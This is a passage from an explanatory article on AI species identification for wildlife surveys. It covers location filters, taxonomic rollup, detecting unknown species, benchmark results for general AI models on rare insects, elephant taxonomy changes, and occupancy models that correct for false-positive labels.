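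Even a filter without mistakes excludes a species that has just arrived, because it treats the chance of finding that species as zero, however clear the picture is. If a raccoon escapes from a zoo or a deer species spreads across a border, the output may give the animal the name of a local species, a broader name or none. Such records can matter more than thousands of routine ones, because an invasive species is easiest to remove while its numbers are small. Nobody seems to have documented a filter hiding a new arrival, but such a case would be hard to notice, since the excluded name does not appear in the results.

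A filter can hide a forgotten population in the same way. A filter based on recent sightings might have excluded the plains-wanderer west of Melbourne, where nobody had recorded it for more than three decades. Allen-Ankins and colleagues searched for each species only at sites within the government's map of its possible habitat, so they could not have found it elsewhere. They note that the recordings from other sites still exist and that someone could search them later.

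eBird's data-entry filter avoids this by flagging unexpected birds without deleting them. When someone enters one, the app asks for comments, and volunteers review the sighting before it joins the dataset, according to Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*. A camera or sound project can do something similar by saving the unfiltered scores. It uses the filtered names for routine work, and an expert regularly looks at the highest-scoring detections of the excluded species.

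### Working with few examples

The manumea recogniser and the Australian similarity search show that one recording can be enough to start a search. Both rely on a model already trained to distinguish thousands of other sounds. The main weakness is that one example covers only one kind of call, so a search based on a song may miss alarm calls. Allen-Ankins and colleagues therefore advise using several examples that cover the species' range of calls.

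The first search then supplies local training data. Allen-Ankins and colleagues had more than 37,000 checked clips, of which over 14,000 contained the right species. They used these to train a small classifier for each of the 33 species with at least 30 real calls. The false detections were also useful as examples of local sounds that BirdNET confuses with the species. *Towards automated detection of the endangered southern black-throated finch* (Allen-Ankins, Mula Laguna and Schwarzkopf, 2024) had earlier recommended adding such sounds to the training data.

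The new classifiers had an average precision-recall area of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. For the 23 species that BirdNET could already identify, they averaged 0.17 higher than BirdNET. The improvement is probably real, but 0.96 is likely too high for a new site. The researchers do not say that they kept the test sites separate, so calls of the same bird may have been in both the training and test data. Also, more than a third of the checked clips were real calls, a far higher share than in unsorted recordings. Eight of the 41 species found, the ones that need help most, had too few calls for a classifier.

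A project can make synthetic training photographs by pasting cut-out animals into empty pictures from its own cameras, or by generating the animals with AI. Pasting adds new backgrounds but no new poses. A generator can produce new poses, but if it was trained on few pictures of the species, it may add false markings, as the AI tool did with the oriole in Brazil. The test set therefore has to consist of real photographs from cameras whose pictures were not used in training. If the project has only 15 real photographs, it may be better to keep most of them for testing and have people check every picture likely to show the species.

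### Checking a search and recording its result

When a search uses a low threshold, people should check every detection of the target species. If there are too many, they can start with the ten highest-scoring clips at each site and move on once they have confirmed the species there. At the remaining sites, they have to check further down the list before reporting the species as absent. Two people who know the species and its look-alikes should judge each promising clip separately, without seeing the score. If they disagree, the record stays unresolved.

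The project should then look for a second kind of evidence. Running another classifier on the same clip is a poor substitute, because a look-alike that misled one model will often mislead the other. If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would cut the 100 false reports in the image example to about 0.1, but with shared errors many more would remain.

Evidence from a different source is less likely to share the same error. Indigenous rangers searching for night parrots in Western Australia recorded calls and also found feathers and nests with eggs, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Rare and Elusive Australian Bird, Once Thought Extinct for 100 Years, Discovered*. Imperfect evidence can be enough. *What Does It Take To Rediscover a Lost Bird?* (Foster, 2026) describes how experts accepted the rediscovery of the broad-billed fairywren in Indonesia from a very blurred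 photograph and faint sound recordings. The photograph showed the bird's colour zones, and the recordings captured the structure, pitch and speed of its calls.

If the search finds nothing, the project should record where and when the devices were working, how far away they could detect the species, and what the weather was like. It should also save the model version, the threshold, the location filter, the number of clips people checked and the estimated chance of detection. Another team can use a result such as "No night parrots detected within 200 metres of this recorder on six calm nights in May". If that team has the original recordings, it can also search them again when a better recogniser or a new example call becomes available.

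## Handling look-alikes, unknown species and changed names

A better threshold cannot fix every wrong name. The picture may not show the feature that separates two similar species, the species may be missing from the model's list, or taxonomists may have changed the name since someone labelled the training pictures. These errors look the same in the output but need different remedies.

### Reporting a genus when the species is uncertain

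Taxonomic rollup deals with look-alikes by adding their scores. Suppose a camera in a European wood photographs the back half of a small brown carnivore at night. The classifier scores the animal 0.45 for pine marten, 0.40 for stone marten and 0.15 for polecat, and the project accepts only scores of at least 0.75.

| Level | Best candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pine marten | 0.45 |
| Genus | Martens (*Martes*) | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
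| Family | Weasel family | 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.00 |

The best species score is too low, so the software adds up the scores within each genus. The two martens together reach 0.85, so it reports "marten". With a threshold of 0.9, it would have gone up one more level and reported the weasel family, which includes the polecat.

The genus total is still a confidence score, so it needs calibration like any other. Adding species scores also makes sense only if the classifier divides a fixed total among its labels. BirdNET scores each species separately, so two similar warblers could score 0.8 and 0.7, and their sum of 1.5 would be meaningless. An audio project can instead treat the two warblers as one group and have an expert check how often detections labelled as either species are in fact one of the two.

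In *Introducing TropiCam-AI*, Zampetti, Santini and colleagues (2026) applied rollup to monkeys, other mammals and birds in the forest canopy of Central and South America. TropiCam-AI has 84 labels and a default threshold of 0.75. If no species reaches the threshold, the model adds up the scores by genus, family, order and class in turn, and returns "unknown animal" if even the class total is too low. In one picture, the main clue was part of a black spider monkey's tail. The species scored 64.3% and the genus also fell short, so the model returned the spider monkey's family, at 83.1%.

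Rollup raised TropiCam-AI's accuracy on its test pictures from 90.7% to 95.0%, but the second figure includes answers that were correct only to genus or even order. For the titi monkey *Cheracebus torquatus*, recall rose from 0% to 58.6%, mostly because the model now labelled it "primate", which is correct but useless in a survey of titis. On pictures from a separate survey in the Brazilian Amazon, recall was 83.7% with a threshold of 0.75 and 93.3% with 0.95. A higher threshold can only make answers broader, so a project that reports accuracy after rollup should also report what share of the answers named a species.

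Rollup works best when look-alikes are close relatives. TropiCam-AI often mistook moustached tamarins for saddleback tamarins, which belong to another genus, so adding up scores within a genus does not help. Hoverflies that resemble wasps belong to a different order from wasps, so the combined score might not pass the threshold until the rollup reached "insect".

SpeciesNet's location filter can also produce a broad name. A genus name may therefore mean either that two species had similar scores or that the filter excluded a high-scoring species. According to Google's documentation, the output file records which step produced each answer, so users can tell the two cases apart.

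Some species cannot be told apart in any photograph, yet a model may still give one of them a score of 0.95, perhaps because most of its training pictures carried that name. A score that high never triggers rollup, so the project should decide beforehand to report these species as a group, whatever the score. Zampetti and colleagues used group labels, such as a single label for toucans of the genus *Ramphastos*, where experts could not name the species or there were too few pictures of it.

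*CrypticBio* (Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren, 2025) lists 52,000 groups of look-alike species, collected from iNaturalist. Two species share a group if users have identified a record as one and later corrected it to the other. In a test on 158 species from groups centred on common species, the best of four models identified 58.9% of the pictures correctly. Adding the location raised this to 61.9%.

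In their tests, location never added more than five percentage points. It did not help with endangered species at all, possibly because iNaturalist hides the exact locations of many of them. The list can easily miss the most important pairs, those that nobody can separate in a photograph, because a pair is added only after somebody has told the two species apart. For those pairs, the project has to ask a specialist.

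### When the species is not on the model's list

A standard classifier ranks one of its labels highest even when a moth belongs to none of them. Open-set recognition aims to detect such cases so that the software can return "unknown" instead. Withholding a species name in this way is called abstention.

The simplest method flags a picture as a possible unknown species when its highest score is low. This catches an unfamiliar moth that looks a little like many known species, because the score is spread over many labels, but it misses a moth that looks very much like one of them.

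Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, compared 38 methods for detecting unknown species, using moths from three regions. They trained classifiers on each region's known moths, then tested the methods on pictures of known moths and three kinds of unknown animal: moths recorded in or just outside the region but missing from the training data, moths from Australia, and animals other than moths, mostly insects. The table shows the best result in the main comparison for each case, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a method gives a random unknown animal a higher "unknown" score than a random known moth. Guessing would give 50%.

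| Region | Unknown moths from the area | Moths from Australia | Animals other than moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 87.4% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| Western Europe | 86.0% | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Central America | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Unknown moths were hardest to recognise as unknown when they came from the same area as the known ones. Of the unknown species from northeastern North America, 75% shared a genus with a known moth, compared with 12% of those from Australia. This is a problem for species discovery, because an undescribed moth is likely to have close relatives nearby. An invasive moth from another continent should be easier to notice.

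The simplest method scored between 86% and 87% on local moths in every region, close to the best result each time. Any project that stores its scores can use it. Training the model on moths from elsewhere, as examples of species not on the list, also helped in Central America. When Chen and colleagues replaced those moths with unrelated everyday pictures, the result for one method fell from 90.1% to 85.3%.

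They simulated most of the unknown species by leaving described ones out of training. For a more realistic test, they went to Barro Colorado Island in Panama and photographed 133 species missing from the training data, 59 of which are probably new to science. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CUBE* that a new method reached an AUROC of 96.1% on these pictures in October 2026, and 95.8% on the other local moths of Central America. Most of the progress since 2025 seems to come from a better underlying network, since one of the simple methods by Chen and colleagues reached 95.0% with the same network.

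Despite its AUROC of 96%, the new method can produce mostly false alarms when unknown species are rare, as they were in this test. At a threshold that catches 95% of the island pictures, it also flags 16.1% of the known moths. If the known moths were the benchmark's 18,163 test pictures, it would flag 187 of the 197 island pictures and about 2,920 pictures of known species, so only about 6% of the flagged pictures would show unknown species.

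An expert would then look at about 17 flagged pictures to find each unknown moth, compared with 93 pictures chosen at random. That saves much work, but a flag alone is poor evidence of a new species. In a forest where half of the moths are missing from the list, about 86% of the pictures flagged at the same threshold would show unlisted moths. Both figures are probably too optimistic for automatic moth cameras, because the benchmark uses sharper pictures than those cameras take.

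### Whether general AI models know when to decline

General AI models have no fixed list, so users can ask them to answer "unknown" when they are unsure. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models from 2024 and 2025, using 200 iNaturalist pictures of insects and 237 pictures of rarely photographed insects, mostly from light traps in Central and South America. The paper calls the second group "novel", meaning the models had probably never seen the species, although experts may be able to name some of them.

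| Model | Known insects given a species name | Novel insects handled correctly, usually by declining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Claude 3 Opus did best on the novel insects, but it never named a species for the known ones either. Random guessing would score about 50% on both groups, and GPT-4.1 was not far above that.

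The first column counts any species name, right or wrong. GPT-4.1 identified the order of the known insects perfectly, but its species F1 was 0, so none of its species names seems to have been correct. The highest species F1 was 3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

How often a model declines to name a species also depends heavily on how it is used. Lesperance, Ratnasingham and Taylor (2025), in *Taxonomic Reasoning for Rare Arthropods*, gave GPT-4o 240 pictures of insects, spiders and their relatives, and told it to decline when uncertain. It named a species for 230, with an average accuracy of 24.8%. In TerraIncognita, the same model named a species for only 16.5% of the known insects. The pictures and prompts both differed, so a group cannot assume that a model will decline as often on the group's own photographs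 as it did in a published test.

Lesperance and colleagues then had GPT-4o describe each picture in words and compare the description with passages from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikispecies. This version named no species. It named a genus three times, correctly each time, and a family 35 times, with 65.7% accuracy. GPT-4o had named a family for all 240 pictures when it worked from them directly, with 74.6% accuracy. The extra step prevented wrong species names but also lost many correct and useful family names.

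Any project can find many of the local species missing from its model in advance by comparing a checklist with the model's labels. For each missing species, someone who knows the group should write down which labelled species it most resembles. An expert should then check a sample of the pictures given that label, including those with high scores, because the model may never mark a close look-alike as "unknown".

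### One elephant becomes two

Species names can also go out of date. If taxonomists only rename a species, a project can replace the old name everywhere. If they merge two species, the project can combine their records. A split is harder to handle because each old record could belong to either of the new species. Newly described species, such as the porcupine *Coendou vossi*, often cause the same difficulty because older records of them are filed under another species' name.

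Splitting a species in two can change its conservation status. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, used to assess all African elephants as one species and listed it as Vulnerable. In March 2021 it assessed them as two species for the first time, listing the savanna elephant as Endangered and the forest elephant as Critically Endangered. Forest elephants had declined by more than 86% in 31 years, which the combined assessment had partly hidden.

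The scientific name *Loxodonta africana* used to cover both savanna and forest elephants. It now refers only to the savanna elephant, and the forest elephant is *Loxodonta cyclotis*. An old record of *Loxodonta africana* may therefore refer to a forest elephant, even though the name is still in use.

Suppose a camera network takes 1,000 elephant pictures every year, and its model labels all of them *Loxodonta africana*. After three years, the network switches to a model that separates the two African elephant species.

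| Location | Pictures a year | Name from the old model | Name from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest in Gabon | 500 | *L. africana* | *L. cyclotis* |
| Savanna in Tanzania | 400 | *L. africana* | *L. africana* |
| Kibale National Park, Uganda | 100 | *L. africana* | 50 of each |

The Gabonese pictures can be relabelled as forest elephants, because only that species lives in Gabon, and the Tanzanian ones can keep their name. In Kibale, forest and savanna elephants interbreed. Ears and tusks in a photograph give some indication of species, but hybrids can look like either species or something in between, so a reliable identification needs DNA, for example from dung. Without it, the old Kibale records should be labelled only "African elephant", as should any record without a precise location.

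If nobody corrects the old records, the number of *Loxodonta africana* pictures drops from 1,000 to 450 in the year of the switch. That looks like a 55% decline, although no elephant has died. Forest elephants, meanwhile, seem to appear for the first time that year. A real decline of 50% over three generations can be enough to class a species as Endangered on the Red List.

The network can avoid both errors by publishing one trend for all African elephants and separate trends for Gabon and Tanzania. It should also mark the records it named by location. Those records cannot serve as evidence of where each species lives, because their names came from a range map.

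Old labels also cause errors in new models. A model retrained on Gabonese pictures labelled *Loxodonta africana* learns to give forest elephants the savanna elephant's name, and a test on pictures with the same labels will not reveal the error.

A developer can rename a species without retraining the model, because the network only produces a score for each numbered label and a separate file supplies the names. If a species is split in two, the network still has one number for both, so the developer has to either relabel the pictures and retrain the model or replace the species name with a broader one.

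Name corrections may also reach users late. SpeciesNet's developers corrected its taxonomy in December 2025, but agentmorris noted that the changes would not take effect until the next model package release. Two projects that installed SpeciesNet at different times can therefore get different names for the same animal.

### Which name counts as correct

Geneticists had argued since at least 2001 that Africa has two elephant species. The IUCN's elephant specialists delayed recognizing the split for years, partly because they feared that acting hastily would leave hybrids without a clear conservation status. When the Red List separated the two species in 2021, the wildlife-trade treaty CITES still treated them as one. The correct name for an elephant photographed in Gabon then depended on whether it was for a Red List assessment or a trade permit.

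A sharper photograph cannot settle a disagreement like this, because the taxonomists disagree about where to draw the line between species, not about what the animal looks like. A model that answers "forest elephant" is right under one species list and wrong under another, so an accuracy figure is meaningful only if it is reported with the list used.

DNA does not remove the problem either, because someone must still decide how large a difference makes a new species. Following a common rule of thumb, Chen and colleagues counted a moth as probably undescribed if its DNA barcode, a short standard stretch of DNA, differed by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database. Some of their moths differed by more than 7% and would pass most cut-offs, but a higher cut-off could reduce the total of 59.

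If a species boundary is in dispute, the project can report accuracy both under its chosen species list and with the disputed species combined. If a model scores 70% on the first measure and 98% on the second, nearly all of its errors are confusions between the disputed species. Such errors hardly affect a count of all elephants but matter a great deal in a plan for protecting forest elephants.

### Preparing for the next revision

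Before a survey begins, the project should choose a dated edition of a species list and convert all its labels to the names in that edition. Zampetti and colleagues did this with the 2025 Catalogue of Life, a global list of species, because their pictures came from many projects. If a permit or a law uses another list, the project should also store the species' name from that list.

Each record also needs the model version, the threshold, the location filter and the original scores. SpeciesNet's output file includes the model version and, by default, the five highest-scoring labels before the location filter is applied. Five can be too few. If ten similar rodent species in one genus each score 0.09, the genus total is 0.90, but the five stored scores add up to only 0.45. Users can also set the software to save raw scores for particular species, which is worth doing for any group that taxonomists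 are likely to revise. MegaDetector's software can run SpeciesNet with rollup switched off, so a project can keep the species-level labels alongside the broader ones.

The original pictures and recordings matter even more than the scores, because a new model can't re-identify species from a spreadsheet of names. For groups whose species can't be told apart in photographs, the project should also collect vouchers, physical samples that a museum keeps for others to examine later. A voucher can be a whole moth, or a little hair or dung found near a camera.

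When taxonomists revise a group, the project should keep the old names and add the new ones in a separate column, noting whether each new name is based on the location, DNA or re-examining the picture. It should then run the new model on the pictures from every year so that the whole trend comes from one model. If that is too much work, it can run both models on the same sample of pictures and combine the counts for species that were split. Any remaining difference between the models' counts comes from differences in their errors, and the project has to correct for it before joining the old and new parts of the trend.

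## Estimating where species live from labels that contain errors

A conservation plan often depends on an estimate built from thousands of identifications, such as the share of a region's woods where a species lives. Ecologists usually estimate this share, called occupancy, with a statistical model that corrects for animals the survey missed. The standard model assumes that the data contain no false positives, meaning reports of a species where it is absent. AI labels break that assumption, and even a few false positives can badly distort the estimate.

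### How an occupancy model corrects for missed animals

An occupancy model needs several visits to each site. For a camera or recorder, a "visit" is usually a fixed period, such as a day. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, write the ordinary model in two steps, which in simplified form are:

z ~ Bernoulli(ψ)

y ~ Bernoulli(z × p)

A Bernoulli distribution works like the toss of a weighted coin. The first toss determines whether the species lives at a site (z = 1) or not (z = 0), and the probability that it does, ψ, is called the occupancy. The second determines whether a visit records the species (y = 1), which happens with probability p if the site is occupied. Both probabilities can depend on local conditions. For example, ψ might rise with elevation and p might fall in bad weather.

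Suppose a survey visits 100 sites five times each and records a species at 33 of them, on an average of 1.8 of the five visits. That pattern fits a p, the chance of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site, of about 0.3. The survey would then miss the species on all five visits at 17% of the occupied sites. The 33 sites are therefore about 83% of the occupied ones, and the model estimates that the species occupies 40% of the sites surveyed.

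The model assumes that the species neither arrives nor leaves during the survey. It also assumes that every record is real, because z × p is zero at an empty site, so it treats any site with a single record as certainly occupied. That is reasonable if an ecologist has held the frog, but not if a classifier has labelled a blurred picture. The assumption also matters for protection, since Haucke and colleagues note that the IUCN Red List guidelines accept occupancy models in analyses of extinction risk.

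### How false positives inflate occupancy

Suppose a species lives at 20 of 100 sites, and every visit to those sites detects it. Each visit to one of the 80 empty sites has a 1% chance of producing a false positive. Over ten visits, an empty site has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one false positive. On average, about 7.6 empty sites then look occupied, and the estimated share of occupied sites rises from 20% to nearly 28%.

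The ordinary model cannot correct for false records. The seven or eight sites wrongly counted as occupied usually have only one record in ten visits, so the model lowers its estimate of the detection probability, p, from 100% to about 75%. Its occupancy estimate stays at 28%.

More visits normally improve a survey, but here they make the error worse:

| Visits to each site | Empty sites that look occupied | Apparent occupancy |
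|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 24% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 28% |
| 30 | 20.8 | 41% |
| 100 | 50.7 | 71% |

*Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, Nichols and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern in simulations, where adding more sites did little to help.

A 1% chance of a false positive per visit is also low for AI labels. If a camera takes 50 pictures a day of other animals or moving grass, and the model labels one in 1,000 of them as the species, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5% a day. After ten days, just over half of the 100 sites would look occupied. A recorder running around the clock produces so many three-second segments that even a false-positive rate of one in a million gives a 3% chance of at least one false positive each day.

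### A model that allows for false positives

Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, added one more unknown to the model. They write p₁₁ for the chance that a visit reports the species at an occupied site and p₁₀ for the chance that it does so at an empty one. If site i has reports on yᵢ of its T visits, the likelihood, which measures how well a set of values fits the data, is:

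L(ψ, p₁₁, p₁₀) ∝ ∏ᵢ [ψ × p₁₁^yᵢ × (1 − p₁₁)^(T − yᵢ) + (1 − ψ) × p₁₀^yᵢ × (1 − p₁₀)^(T − yᵢ)]

For each site, the formula adds the probabilities of two possible explanations for its reports. Either the site is occupied and the reports came at the rate p₁₁, or it is empty and they came at the rate p₁₀. The formula multiplies these sums across all sites, and software searches for the values of ψ, p₁₁ and p₁₀ that maximize the product. Setting p₁₀ to zero gives the ordinary model.

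The table shows how much the two models' results differ for a site with few reports in ten visits, when ψ is 20% and p₁₁ is 60%. The false-positive model uses a p₁₀ of 1%.

| Visits with a report | Chance that the site is occupied, ordinary model | Chance that the site is occupied, false-positive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 39% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% |

Royle and Link tried the model on birds at 50 stops along a North American survey route, each visited 11 times in about a month. Allowing for false positives lowered the estimated occupancy of the common yellowthroat from 72% to 36%. For the song sparrow it fell from 52% to 41%, although the estimated chance of a false positive was only 1.9% per visit.

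However, the reports alone cannot show which sites are occupied. Suppose 80% of the sites have reports on 70% of visits, and the other 20% on 40% of visits. Occupancy could be 80%, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 40%, or it could be 20%, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 70%. Both sets of values give the same likelihood, so more data of the same kind would not show which set is correct.

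Royle and Link choose between the two solutions by assuming that p₁₁, the chance of reporting the species where it is present, is higher than p₁₀, the chance of reporting it where it is absent. The sites with more reports are then the occupied ones. This assumption usually makes sense, but it can fail with AI labels. If a classifier recognises a rare cat on only 5% of visits but mislabels a common look-alike as that cat on 20% of visits, the model will treat the look-alike's sites as the rare cat's.

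How often a species is reported can also vary between sites for reasons other than false positives. The model lowered the ovenbird's estimated occupancy from 84% to about 43%, but Royle and Link doubt that trained observers often misidentify its distinctive song. Ovenbirds may have lived at nearly every stop and been easier to detect at some than at others. The reports fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the survey. AI surveys have the same problem, because a camera facing dense bushes may record few animals even where there are many.

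The estimates can also be very imprecise. In simulations with 100 sites, five visits, a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the estimates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points around a true occupancy of 60%.

### Settling the question with checked records

Miller and colleagues solved the problem by adding some records that are certain. In one version of their model, each visit produces no report, an uncertain report or a certain one. The parameter b is the share of reports at occupied sites that are certain.

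| | No report | Uncertain report | Certain report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty site | 1 − p₁₀ | p₁₀ | 0 |
| Occupied site | 1 − p₁₁ | (1 − b) × p₁₁ | b × p₁₁ |

The zero in the table removes the ambiguity because only occupied sites can have reports that are certain. Those sites show what the uncertain reports look like where the species lives. A second version of the model combines an uncertain method with a reliable one, such as listening for frogs on every visit and also catching them in ponds at some of the sites.

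Miller and colleagues tested the approach on data from an experiment in which loudspeakers played frog calls, so they knew which sites counted as occupied. The ordinary model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. Once they treated a small share of the correct reports as certain, both versions of their model were highly accurate. In a real survey of 124 sites in Maryland, allowing for false positives cut the pickerel frog's estimated occupancy by more than half, but the data only barely favoured the false-positive model for that species, and nobody knew the true occupancy.

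In simulations by Miller and colleagues, keeping uncertain reports gave better estimates than deleting them, because a site with many uncertain reports is still more likely to be occupied than a site with none.

A camera project can get reliable records by having an expert check every AI report from two randomly chosen days at each site. The only false positives left on those days are ones the expert misses, while the other days remain uncertain. In the example with 20 occupied sites out of 100, the expert would check only about 42 reports. The checked days have to be typical of the rest, because the model applies estimates from them to the whole survey.

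### Using prior knowledge or scores

A project that cannot check enough records can use what people already know about the classifier. *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models* (Monchy, 2025) does this with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior, meaning a range of values considered plausible beforehand. If earlier tests showed a false-positive rate of about 2%, the prior makes values near 2% likely and a value of 70% almost impossible, which is enough to reject the wrong one of the two solutions above. In simulations, such priors gave less biased estimates than a default prior with no information about identification errors.

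An error rate measured at one site may be wrong at another. Precision makes an especially poor prior because it changes with the share of images that contain the species. The false positive rate, which is the share of images without the species that the model labels as the species, is a little safer, but it also depends on which look-alikes live nearby. A wide prior based on local tests is better than a narrow one copied from the developer's website.

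A classifier's scores are a third source of information. Haucke and colleagues fit two bell curves to these scores, one for visits with the species and one for visits without it. The better a score fits the first curve relative to the second, the stronger the evidence that the visit had the species. Suppose the species lives at a site and 20% of visits detect it, so the odds of a detection on any one visit are 1 to 4. A score ten times as likely under the first curve as under the second raises those odds to 10 to 4, or a 71% probability. The model therefore treats scores of 0.6 and 0.95 as different amounts of evidence instead of counting both as a plain "yes".

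They combined this with a method for choosing which visits an expert should review. At each step, the method picks the visits whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about occupancy. They tested it with SpeciesNet scores for 25 species in camera-trap images and Perch 2.0 scores for 50 bird species in sound recordings. The goal was to match an ordinary occupancy model fitted to all the existing expert labels.

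The scores alone gave an average agreement of 0.89 for the camera data and 0.74 for the sound data, where 1 is a perfect match. For the median species, reviewing at most 50 camera days or 60 ten-minute recordings was enough to come close to the full result on each measure. Listening to 60 recordings takes ten hours, whereas listening to all 1,302 would have taken 217.

Those savings apply to common species, because the test used only the most widespread ones in each collection. The bell curves also didn't fit perfectly. For most species, visits labelled as non-detections had higher scores at occupied sites than at sites without detections, partly because some of the expert labels were wrong. Scores are also little help in telling a species from a look-alike that scores just as high.

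### When the project needs counts

Some projects estimate how many animals a site has, not only whether it has any. In a count, a false positive adds one animal and a missed animal subtracts one, so the two kinds of error partly cancel. The total can by luck be right even if many labels are wrong.

*Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Spence and colleagues (2025) that uses two counts for each site, one from human labels and one from AI labels. In a combined model like this, a small number of reliable human labels can show how far off the much more plentiful AI labels tend to be. The model uses only the AI's final labels, so it discards information about how confident the AI was in each one.

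Cohen and colleagues also warn that removing all low-scoring images can bias the results. A threshold would make deer half hidden by undergrowth seem scarcer than they are, much as it does with birds beside a noisy road. Their model keeps all the scores, and they use it to study the body condition of white-tailed deer, combining AI scores for 104,464 images with only 92 scores from people.

### How well AI labels reproduce experts' results

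Several studies have fitted the same statistical model twice, once to AI labels and once to expert labels, instead of modelling false positives. Whytock and colleagues did this in 2021 using labels from the Gabon AI model that had performed well at 227 new camera stations. Their paper, *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, reports that the two sets of labels gave equivalent occupancy estimates for three of the four species tested.

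Cole and colleagues made a similar comparison for bird sound in 2022, using BirdNET's detections of 13 species in California. The occupancy estimates and habitat associations were similar to those from human-annotated recordings. However, the occupancy model estimated the false-positive rate using 100 detections of each species that people had checked. In a study of lynx and their prey, *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference* reached similar ecological conclusions from AI and expert labels, even though the classifier's performance was only average.

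In a 2026 study led by Daniel Thornton of Washington State University, researchers ran SpeciesNet on pictures from Washington, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, without anyone reviewing the results. Ferguson reports in *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* that the AI-based and expert-based models agreed in roughly 85% to 90% of cases on where animals occur and which environmental factors affect them. The analysis took about a week instead of months.

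According to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the AI-based models recovered many of the same links between species and conditions such as elevation as those based on expert labels. Co-author Dan Morris of Google helped create SpeciesNet, but the comparison with expert labels makes the result hard to dismiss for that reason. More importantly, the study covered a small subset of species, and rare or easily confused ones still caused problems. Agreement of 85% to 90% also means that 10% to 15% of conclusions differed, and researchers without expert labels cannot tell which ones.

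### Kenya and Nepal

*Deep learning‐based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, by Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, shows which results stay close to experts' when a classifier becomes less accurate. The researchers deliberately mislabelled or removed some of the training data, trained new models, and compared their results with experts' for 20 mammal species in Kenya and eight in Nepal.

The number of species recorded at each camera stayed close to the experts' number when up to 10% of the training labels were wrong, or when half of the training pictures were missing. This does not mean that 10% of the labels the model produces can be wrong without affecting the results.

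The occupancy results varied much more by species. In Kenya, the AI labels consistently showed that elephants and zebras were more common farther from buildings and farms, even after 10% of the training labels had been changed. They did not show this for eland. Expert labels gave no clear pattern for Grant's gazelle, but many sets of AI labels did, probably because the classifiers had confused it with Thomson's gazelle, which occurred more often near people.

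In Nepal, experts' labels showed that sambar, a large deer, occurred more often inside the national park than on unprotected land. The standard classifier's labels did not show this difference. Labels from some of the deliberately worsened classifiers did show it, but apparently only because those classifiers mislabelled more animals of other species as sambar.

Daily activity patterns usually matched well, with most species scoring between 0.8 and 1 on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. As the classifiers got worse, their labels mainly exaggerated daytime activity, and some species dropped out because too few detections remained. The averages exclude those species, which makes the poorer classifiers look better than they were.

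The test conditions were also easier than those at a new site, because the training and test pictures came from the same cameras at different times, and the researchers left out species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test data.

### Rabbits and hares in Spain

The least encouraging results come from Doñana National Park in Spain. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, compared expert labels for 51,588 images from 35 cameras with labels from online volunteers and two classifiers. They fitted ordinary occupancy models to the first 30 days of data. The table shows the median estimate across the park for three of the animal groups:

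| | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Badger | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

EfficientNet was trained mostly on local images, while DeepFaune is a general model for European mammals. Both worked well for deer, but DeepFaune's labels made rabbits and hares seem about three times as widespread as they were. Rabbits have declined sharply, and the endangered Iberian lynx depends on them for food, so such an overestimate could make poor lynx habitat look suitable.

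Santoro and colleagues then simulated surveys with different levels of precision and recall. Low precision caused by far the largest errors in the occupancy estimates. A one-standard-deviation increase in precision had about 23 times as much effect on the error as the same increase in recall. A survey that misses an animal in one picture may detect it in another from the same day or a later day, whereas a single false positive records the species as detected for the whole period.

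In the simulation, species that were easier to detect had larger errors when precision was low. This effect is probably exaggerated, because the simulation held precision fixed, so a species with twice as many real detections automatically got twice as many false ones. In a real survey, the number of false positives depends mainly on the look-alikes and the scenery, so a species with more real detections usually has higher precision.

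### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the difference comes from the choice of species. False positives can add at most two sites for deer that live at 98 of 100 sites, but up to 76 for rabbits that live at 24. Common animals also have more training pictures. Thornton's team and the researchers in Kenya and Nepal mostly compared animals with enough detections to analyse.

The classifier's confidence threshold also affects the estimates. Santoro and colleagues set DeepFaune to its lowest allowed threshold, 0.25, which lets in many false positives. The Kenya and Nepal study used 0.70, so its classifiers missed more animals but made fewer false reports. An ordinary occupancy model can correct for misses as long as the species is detected on some visits. Santoro and colleagues might have got much better estimates for rabbits with a higher threshold, but they did not report testing one.

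Ferguson attributes the good results in Thornton's study to repeated observations, on the grounds that they make occupancy models robust to individual mistakes. That is true for missed animals but not for false positives, since every extra visit is another chance to record one. Repeated visits help with false positives only if the model accounts for these errors, as Royle and Link's model does.

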